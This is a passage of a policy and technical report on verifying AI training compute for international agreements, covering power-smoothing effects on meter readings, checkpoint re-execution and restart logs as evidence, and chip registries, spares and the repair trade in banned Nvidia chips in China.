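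The biggest obstacle may be power smoothing, which operators install for reasons unrelated to verification. Fortune (2026) reports that rapid power swings subject data centers' own equipment to repeated shocks. Grid companies may also limit how fast a site's power can change. Choukse and colleagues cite an example rule that restricts swings between 0.1 and 20 hertz, a range that includes nearly all the training rhythms described here.

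Operators have several ways to meet such limits:

- Software can give GPUs meaningless calculations to do while they wait. Meta used this on a site with 83,000 GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses and slowed training by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar tool.
- Newer GPUs can limit their own changes in power. Nvidia lists adjustable ramp rates, minimum power levels and delayed stops among the features of its GB200.
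- Batteries can absorb the swings. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype for a single rack that turns a sudden 80% drop into a gradual decline over tens of seconds.

This kind of smoothing should affect the rhythm much more than the drops caused by failures. If a job's power swings by 56 megawatts, a battery needs to store about 5 kilowatt-hours to cover a 0.3-second pause, but about 9,300 kilowatt-hours to cover a ten-minute restart. A site with batteries sized only for the rhythm would still show long drops in power, but with sloping edges. In Meta's replica test, software that prevents abrupt power changes also lengthened the stop, which would, if anything, make the drop easier to see.

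If a battery smooths the power, the verifier can still record the original rhythm by placing a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. Moving the meter doesn't help against software smoothing, because the GPU itself draws the extra power. If the smoothing software shuts down with the training job, power still drops during a restart, but if it keeps running, it could hide the drop by keeping each GPU drawing hundreds of watts while no training takes place.

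## Checkpoints and restart logs as evidence of what was trained

Developers save checkpoints so they can resume training after a failure, and the same files could let an outsider check what they trained. A verifier would pick two checkpoints, rerun the training between them on trusted hardware and see whether the result matches the second checkpoint. So far, researchers have tested this only on small models. Storing enough checkpoints for a frontier run would be cheap, but the run might stop and restart thousands of times. Unless the operator records each restart carefully, segments it reported honestly could fail the check, and an operator could disguise hidden work as training redone after a restart.

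### Repeating a piece of the run

The method grew out of a question about ownership. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer could prove it had trained a model by producing the intermediate checkpoints, which someone who stole only the finished model would lack. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this to check whether developers follow rules on large training runs. The operator keeps a training transcript, which holds the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The check has four steps:

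1. During training, each chip occasionally copies the part of the model in its memory, at random times, and records a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the original changes.
2. The operator gives the verifier hashes of the training transcript. These commit the operator to the contents without revealing them.
3. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints. The operator loads the files for those segments onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
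4. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training and reports only whether the results match.

Honest repeats can differ slightly because of rounding, so the verifier needs a measure of how much difference is too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compare the mismatch with how far the model moved during the segment. If W₀ and W₁ are the operator's two checkpoints and V is the verifier's result,

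error = ‖V − W₁‖ / [½(‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)]

An error of zero means that the two results match exactly, and an error near 1 means that they are about as far from each other as from their shared starting point. In tests on a model with 124 million parameters, re-running a segment detected cases where the operator had secretly added 5% computer code to the data, or 50% more text of the declared kind.

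The verifier can rerun only a few training segments. If an operator falsified a share q of all segments, the chance that a random sample of n includes a false one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching the operator, the verifier needs to rerun 29 segments if q is 10% and 299 if q is 1%.

Choi and colleagues therefore added tests that need little enough computing to run on every segment. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, so at each checkpoint this improvement should be largest for the data in the segment just before it. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training run. The tests detected a "glued" transcript, which joined the start of one run to the end of another. But they can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. An operator who added a modest amount of such data to a few segments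 would probably escape detection.

An operator might also search for a harmless dataset that would lead to the same final model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose that the operator derive the random order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so that changing one document reshuffles everything. This defense doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during the run. The operator could save the generated answers so that a verifier can repeat the updates, but neither side could fix their order in advance.

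Two later reports describe the method as promising but unfinished. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate keeping transcripts as highly feasible within a year. They rate re-running them as moderately feasible after one to five years of development, mainly because rival states would have to trust the same data center with their models and code. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen further checks against forged transcripts, but say it is unclear which would be enough. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools for verifying a treaty.

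### What a large run already stores

A fault-tolerant training job already produces most of a transcript. It saves checkpoints, records its position in the data and logs its restarts. The operator would mainly need to keep checkpoints it now deletes.

At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes. The next table gives calculated figures for the storage a 90-day run needs, the price of the drives and the time to repeat one segment. It assumes that the run used 100,000 GPUs and that the trusted cluster has 1,000 GPUs of the same type. The drive price is based on Baker and colleagues' figure of $90 for 2 terabytes and excludes servers, electricity and backup copies.

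| One checkpoint kept | Checkpoints | Storage | Price of drives | Time to repeat one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 2,160 | 30 petabytes | $1.4 million | 4 days |
| Every day | 90 | 1.3 petabytes | $57,000 | 100 days |

Hourly checkpoints would fill about an eighth of the storage system Meta used for Llama 3. The drives would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the run, which would be about $860 million at $4 per GPU-hour. Keeping only daily checkpoints would save little money and make each segment too long for a small trusted cluster to repeat. Even with hourly checkpoints, the cluster would need about four months to repeat 29 segments one after another. To shorten this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator repeat a chosen segment on its own chips and save more checkpoints along the way, so that the verifier can pick a much shorter piece to check.

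Restarts also provide a test that requires no extra training, because the job already runs some steps twice, often with a replacement machine the second time. If training is deterministic, both passes should give identical results.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s over 29.5 days and recorded a hash of the model's state at every step. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each restart, the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first pass to confirm that training had resumed correctly.

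If training isn't fully deterministic, two honest passes over the same segment can differ, and a verifier could use the size of that difference to help set an error threshold. But the operator produced both passes, so the verifier would still have to repeat some segments itself.

### Abandoned branches

When a training run returns to an older checkpoint, the work it had done since that checkpoint does not contribute to the final model. Developers also go back deliberately when a model gets worse. A verifier who saw only the checkpoints that led to the final model could not tell what the chips did during the periods whose work was discarded.

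Reflection's Beam run spent only 77% of its time on steps it kept. In a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs, an operator who falsely reported a tenth of the time as discarded work could hide about 22 million GPU-hours. That is about as much as Meta's largest Llama 3 run used in the 54 days for which Meta published data on interruptions.

Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could overstate how often it repeated the same work, and suggest that verifiers require duplicates to be rare. Such a limit would penalize honest operators with unreliable chips. It would be better for operators to record, for every restart, the hash of the checkpoint loaded, the last step completed before the stop and the reason for going back. The verifier could then also rerun some abandoned branches, meaning the steps discarded at a restart. If training is exactly reproducible, the verifier only needs a hash of the branch's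 last step to check the result. Otherwise the operator has to keep a full checkpoint from the branch, because hashes can't show whether two results are close.

Even a perfect transcript of the final run leaves out earlier attempts. Donaghy and colleagues describe an original run in which the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the final training length. They traced the problem to their attention code and changed the model's design. The hashes of the released run can prove how they trained the released model, but not how much compute the original run used.

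### Code that changes at a restart

Developers often change their code when a job restarts, as ByteDance does with non-urgent updates. If a verifier reruns a training segment that spans such a change but uses only one version of the code, an honest operator will fail the test.

The operator can save a checkpoint at every code change, so that no segment of the run contains two versions, and record hashes of the code, settings, libraries and drivers before and after the change. The log entry for the change should also name the checkpoint from which the new version started, because an operator could otherwise present one long run as several short, permitted ones, as Shavit warns. A verifier who follows the entries backward should reach a random starting model that they can recreate from a short seed.

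More versions also mean more code to inspect. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which supposed training code copies finished parameters that the operator has hidden in the data. They propose requiring the code to have a standard structure (a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a simple update), so that the verifier can substitute its own gradient calculation and see whether the result changes.

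A restart on fewer machines can change the order of the data even if the code is unchanged, because ordinary data-loading software divides the data according to the number of workers. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining one fixed sequence for the whole run before dividing it among the GPUs. A small file records the state of the random number generator and how many documents the job has used from each source. A cluster of any size can use that file to continue the same sequence.

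### Missing replicas and vanished copies

Fault-tolerant replicas, as in the design by Salpekar and colleagues, make the training transcript harder to follow, because some steps use less data than planned and a replica that rejoins the run is behind in its own share of the data.

With 12 replicas, a failure every 18 minutes and ten-minute repairs, about 4.6% of the planned data would miss its scheduled training step. Choi and colleagues simulated removing as little as 5% of the data, and their test usually distinguished this from honest training. Ordinary hardware failures could look like cheating. The delays would also accumulate, putting the data further behind the original plan over time.

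The operator can resolve this by recording, for each step, which replicas contributed, each one's position in its data, and the job's learning rate. For 12 replicas, this record is tiny. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo already keeps such a log.

A job that recovers from a copy in another machine's memory may restart from a state that was never written to permanent storage, and the next save overwrites that copy. The verifier can still start from the last stored checkpoint and train forward through the restart, provided the operator recorded a hash of the restored state. Hashing took Donaghy and colleagues about 6 seconds, which is long relative to a 28-second step but less than 0.2% of the time if done once an hour.

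### When honest training doesn't match

Different chips can give different answers to the same sum. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give the example

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

In one calculation whose correct answer is 0.002, an Nvidia A100 returns 0.0020 but an L40S returns 0, because the two chips round and add in different ways. Such differences accumulate over a training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that repeated runs on one type of GPU produced identical models, while runs on different types produced fundamentally different ones.

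The next table compares four ways to deal with this.

| Approach | Slowdown during training | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept small differences | None | Suitable chips and a threshold for error |
| Make training deterministic on one type of chip | Under 0.01% at ByteDance | The same type of chip |
| Use arithmetic that matches on all supported hardware | At least 5 times slower for Open-1B | Almost any modern computer |
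| Imitate the original GPU on a CPU | Almost none | The GPU's type, and a way to reproduce the other operations |

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that their method takes about five times as long as optimized training, but their comparison leaves out hashing. Their measurements imply a slowdown of nearly seven times when every step is hashed, as in their actual run. Frontier developers are unlikely to accept that slowdown. Badash and colleagues matched the GPU's results exactly on large matrix multiplications, but a full training step includes other operations, and CPUs would be slow to repeat a frontier run.

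Deterministic training on one type of chip looks like the most practical choice for a frontier run. The trusted cluster would need the same chips and would have to add numbers in the same order as a cluster many times its size. Open-1B's audit software does this by repeating the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn on a single device, then combining the gradients in the original order. At the speed the team measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and more than two years for the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. The operator must record the type of chip, the arrangement of the machines and the order in which they combined their results, and must add a new entry whenever a restart changes any of these.

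Silent data corruption makes even a perfectly deterministic check unreliable. Baker and colleagues treat hardware errors as very rare, citing studies that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion hours of use. ByteDance's detection system found silent corruption at about 17 times that rate, roughly 500 incidents per billion GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate, one or two of 29 randomly chosen hourly segments from a run on 100,000 GPUs would contain an error. An honest operator who missed those errors would fail an exact test.

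Only the segment where the corruption happened would fail, because the next one starts from a checkpoint that already contains the wrong numbers. Hashes of every step would let the verifier find the first step that differs. The operator could then show which machine it blamed, the results of its own checks and whether it removed the chip. If the operator noticed the problem during training and repeated the step, as Google does, the final transcript should contain no error.

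Some mismatches will stay unexplained because some faults are too rare to reproduce in tests. A verifier could accept a few of these but investigate if there are many more than the known fault rate predicts. A looser threshold would let most small errors pass, but it would also allow small deliberate changes. Meta's deterministic test of individual servers could help confirm a claim of faulty hardware, but it can't show what a whole job trained.

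### Checking the log against repairs and power

An operator could fake a restart log, so the log is much better evidence if it agrees with records that someone else controls. Power readings are the best candidate, because restarts should show up as long drops in power use and the verifier can own the meter.

Suppose the meter records 44 drops in a day. A restart time chosen at random would fall within one minute of a drop only about 6% of the time. An invented log with 44 entries would match about three drops by chance, while a real log should match nearly all 44. One day of readings would be enough to detect a carelessly invented log, though fault-tolerant replicas and power smoothing would make the comparison harder.

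An operator could write the log afterwards to match its own power data. It could rule this out by sending each entry to the verifier within minutes of the restart, with the hash of the checkpoint it loaded. The hashes would commit the operator to thousands of intermediate states, at times determined largely by hardware failures. To hide a forbidden run behind these entries, the operator would need a believable set of checkpoints from a permitted run, and training a decoy model to produce them would take a lot of compute. Power readings alone would confirm only when a large job stopped, not whether it was permitted, because forbidden runs also have failures.

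Repair tickets are weaker evidence. They can link a stop in training to a particular machine, and a ticket from an outside technician or the chip's manufacturer is harder to forge than the operator's own. But many interruptions need only a restart on the same hardware, so a missing ticket proves little. A ticket without a matching restart often has an innocent explanation too, because the machine may have been a spare or failed during other work.

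It is unclear whether anyone has tested these comparisons. The experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Donaghy and colleagues checked data, checkpoints and calculations but did not compare restart logs with power readings or repair tickets. A first test would need no new hardware. An operator could give researchers several weeks of power readings and repair tickets from a finished run, along with the real restart log and several altered copies, and see whether the researchers can identify the real log.

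## Broken, spare and repaired chips in chip accounting

An operator could write off working chips as broken and move them to a site that no verifier monitors. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, inspectors who accept a "normal" number of losses could miss a few hundred to several thousand working chips a year. They can prevent most of this diversion by requiring the operator to keep every removed chip until an inspector has seen it. Idle spares are a harder problem because they are present and working, so inspectors must determine whether they are being used.

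### Recording every chip

A chip registry records each advanced chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that chipmakers put a physical identifier on each chip, and that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that the registry also record where each chip is used and for what declared purpose. Ansari thinks a registry is achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023.

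The model for chip accounting is nuclear material accounting. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, under nonproliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check those accounts on site. For each area they monitor, they report how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is.

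Chips should be easier to account for than uranium. A nuclear fuel plant holds uranium as powder, pellets and scrap, so its measurements never add up perfectly. Chips are separate objects with their own serial numbers, so an inspector can count them exactly. A broken chip can be kept on a shelf with its number still readable, so a registry doesn't need to tolerate any unexplained loss.

Shavit proposes that owners update the registry when they resell or damage a chip, and that inspectors check it by asking to see randomly chosen chips. If an owner reports many chips as lost or destroyed beyond recognition, an investigation would follow. Shavit does not give a threshold for suspicion, which would depend on how many chips normally fail.

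### How many chips need replacing

The number of interruptions is a poor guide to the number of dead chips, but it gives a rough ceiling. Faulty GPUs and high-bandwidth memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days of the Llama 3 run. If each had required a new GPU, the yearly replacement rate would have been

(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) = 9.1%

This figure is probably too high, because many GPUs work again after a reset, the same GPU can fail more than once, and some of the faults were in the links between GPUs. But the count leaves out GPUs that Meta replaced during planned maintenance.

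The same calculation for Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs gives 3.2% a year. But Meta was by then quicker to remove GPUs that showed problems, which reduces interruptions and may increase replacements. So the actual replacement rate could have fallen much less than the calculated rate did.

Temporary removals are far more common. At the failure rates in Meta's planning model, the average GPU would leave service 1.3 times a year, usually because its whole rack was down. An inspector who counted each removal as a lost chip would conclude that the cluster lost more GPUs in a year than it contained.

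A verifier would get a better figure from the manufacturer's records of returned chips. Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, so it should know how often each model comes back and from whom. The verifier could compare an operator's losses with those of other customers whose chips are the same model and, ideally, a similar age.

### What a normal loss rate could hide

Suppose inspectors let an operator write off chips without showing them the chips, as long as the total written off looks normal. The next table gives calculated figures for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The third column gives the range that covers 95% of years if chips fail independently at a constant rate.

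| Yearly replacement rate | Expected replacements | Variation by chance | Additional replacements if the rate is a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | ±60 | 200 |
| 3.2% | 3,200 | ±110 | 640 |
| 9% | 9,000 | ±190 | 1,800 |

Chance alone would hide fewer than 200 missing chips. But real failure rates vary much more than chance would predict, as they did on Meta's RSC-1 cluster, so a rate one-fifth above normal would hardly look suspicious. At a 9% replacement rate, that margin would let an operator divert 1,800 working GPUs. In a year, those GPUs could provide about half the GPU-hours that Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

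A wrong estimate of the normal replacement rate would be worse. If inspectors allowed for 9% of GPUs being replaced each year and only 3.2% needed it, the operator could report 5,800 working GPUs as broken every year. Running for a year, those GPUs would provide more GPU-hours than the whole Llama 3 training run used.

A normal loss rate is therefore useful for deciding which operators to investigate, but it is dangerous as an allowance for missing chips.

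### Proof that a chip is gone

Random checks easily find missing chips that the registry still lists as present. Baker calculates the number of checks needed with the same mathematics as for sampling training segments. If 1,800 of 100,000 chips are missing, 127 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

But if the operator has reported the 1,800 chips as destroyed, they are no longer on the list, and checking the remaining chips won't reveal that they are missing. The inspector has to check the removed chips as well. Suppose the operator reports 10,800 removals, 1,800 of them false. If the operator has to keep every chip it removes, the inspector can ask to see 13 of the chips reported as removed and have the same 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

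Baker suggests three ways to confirm that an operator really destroys chips:

- Inspectors watch the destruction.
- Cameras record it when no inspector is present.
- The operator stores the chips until they are unusable or obsolete.

Inspectors could feasibly watch the operator destroy 9,000 chips a year, because one visit could cover a month's worth (750 chips). Waiting for chips to become obsolete could take a long time. Chinese firms were still repairing Nvidia's A100 about five years after its release.

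Shavit's design identifies each chip by a built-in number, which may be unreadable if the chip no longer powers up. Each chip also needs a visible mark that is hard to copy, or an operator could label a dead chip with a working chip's number. The mark should be on the processor itself, because a repair can replace the board or server around it.

When an operator returns a chip to the manufacturer, the registry needs two linked entries, one for the chip that leaves and one for its replacement. If the manufacturer confirms that it received the old chip, the operator can't keep both chips. The manufacturer then becomes responsible for the old chip and has to account for it if it repairs and resells the chip.

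Checks could also interrupt training. Baker deliberately assumes a large disruption, with each check putting 100 chips out of use for a day. Even then, 127 checks would use less than 0.04% of a 100,000-GPU cluster's yearly capacity. A job that large stops about every half hour anyway, so the operator could remove the selected chips at the next restart while inspectors watch the exits.

This kind of accounting covers only declared chips. Baker found no known case in which a state tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Inspectors would also have to monitor chip factories, so that every chip enters the registry before its first sale.

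### Idle spares

Large reserves of spare chips affect estimates of how much computing a site has done, but not a physical count, since the spares are in the racks and are numbered like any other chip. If a site with 100,000 GPUs keeps eight of every 72 idle, as Meta reportedly does on Prometheus, about 11,100 are in reserve. Over 90 days, they could provide 24 million GPU-hours, more than the Llama 3 run used in its 54 recorded days.

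Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which the operator lists what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. With a reserve this large, the leftover hours alone would be enough for a serious violation, so the verifier needs evidence that the spares were idle.

A site's power meter may not show whether its spare GPUs are in use. Baker and colleagues propose comparing declared computing with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. If a busy GPU draws 560 watts more than an idle one, running all 11,100 spares would add about 6 megawatts, or roughly 10% of the power the site's GPUs use, which a meter could easily detect. But in the design Meta's planners favor, the working GPUs use the power that idle spares leave free, so the site would draw nearly the same power either way. A verifier would then need separate readings for each server or GPU.

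A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a stricter rule. If inspectors can't be sure hardware is not doing prohibited work, the operator has to power it off, and inspectors or approved devices continually check that it stays off. This would work for chips in storage but would conflict with the purpose of a spare, which has to take over within minutes. Some operators also run less urgent work on their spares, and they would have to stop or declare it.

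A hidden job running on spare chips would lose one each time the main job needed a replacement. At Prometheus's improved failure rate, the main job would be interrupted about 40 times a day and would often need a spare. An ordinary synchronous job would make slow progress with these losses, but reinforcement learning or loosely coupled training could tolerate them. A verifier should therefore look for work that can easily continue after losing machines, as well as for a second large synchronous job.

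### Repairing banned chips in China

Repairs can return a chip to use after its owner has written it off. In July 2025, Reuters described a growing trade in China in repairing Nvidia chips that the United States bans from sale there (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, republished by BNN Bloomberg). Two repair companies in Shenzhen said that about a dozen small companies, including themselves, offered the service. The two said they mainly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other chips.

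One of the two had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. It repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and had a test room for 256 servers. The other had switched from renting out GPUs. It could repair up to 200 chips a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price. The work included replacing broken parts, fixing fans and circuit boards, and finding memory faults.

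The repair trade is good evidence that banned chips reached China. The United States banned H100 sales to China before the chip launched, so H100s in Shenzhen repair shops probably arrived by evading the controls. A100s are weaker evidence, because Nvidia could sell them in China for more than two years before the ban. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports more direct confirmation of smuggling: at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers with the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

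The repair figures aren't enough to work out how many chips smugglers brought in. At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so that many repairs would imply 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. The 9.1% rate calculated from the Llama 3 run would imply about 92,000, and a 3.2% rate about 260,000. The companies gave their maximum output, not a count of completed repairs, and some of the chips were legal imports. The other companies' output is unknown.

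The two-to-five-year claim is also unsuitable as a normal loss rate. It implies that 20 to 50% of GPUs need repair each year, at least twice the rough ceiling from the Llama 3 run. Some of the chips in China had run around the clock for years, and the sources said this was making failures more common. A repair may also involve only a fan or a circuit board, after which the same processor returns to service.

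The low price of repairs matters most for a registry. A server with eight Nvidia H20s, which are weaker than H100s, cost more than a million yuan, or at least 125,000 yuan per chip. Repairing an H100 cost at most a sixth of that per-chip price. Broken chips are therefore worth smuggling, and a registry that deletes a chip when it fails could lose track of one that is working again a month later. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones to exceed a limit on computing. Repairs keep those older chips available for longer.

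### Rules on repair, parts and location

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, according to BNN Bloomberg. Elsewhere, its warranty normally lasts three years. Large clusters of smuggled chips should therefore be less reliable, because when a chip fails, the owner has to wait for a repair shop or buy another banned chip. Nvidia said that using restricted products without its support "is a nonstarter, both technically and economically." The repair trade shows that at least some users manage without that support, but it doesn't show that anyone can keep tens of thousands of such chips running in one job.

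Congress is close to tightening the rules. In July 2026, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. Faisal describes this as the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, and none of the three was law:

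- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version banned such servicing outright.
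- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to a registry. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which may differ from the final text. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would meet the requirement, as would signals from the chips. Rehman objects that a customer who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, and argues for random visits. Random visits would also make it harder to borrow broken chips to cover a gap in the count.

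The time a chip takes to answer a trusted server shows roughly where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

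A broken chip can't respond, so any such system needs a rule for unresponsive chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggests treating a large number of them as a sign of evasion. But one rack failure can take 72 GPUs offline at once, and at the rates in Meta's planning model, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would always have a few hundred out of service. The House committee's version would require a report if a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. If that time were a week, most temporary faults would be fixed before a report was due. Even at the 9% rate, the operator would have to explain only about 25 chips a day.

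The industry has given conflicting public and private accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later actions support his account. On November 30, it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

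Tracking alone would not create a complete registry. The House committee's version allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The record would cover only exports, not chips in American data centers. A treaty verifier who arrived years later would need a list of both exported and domestic chips, including those that owners had already scrapped, returned or repaired.
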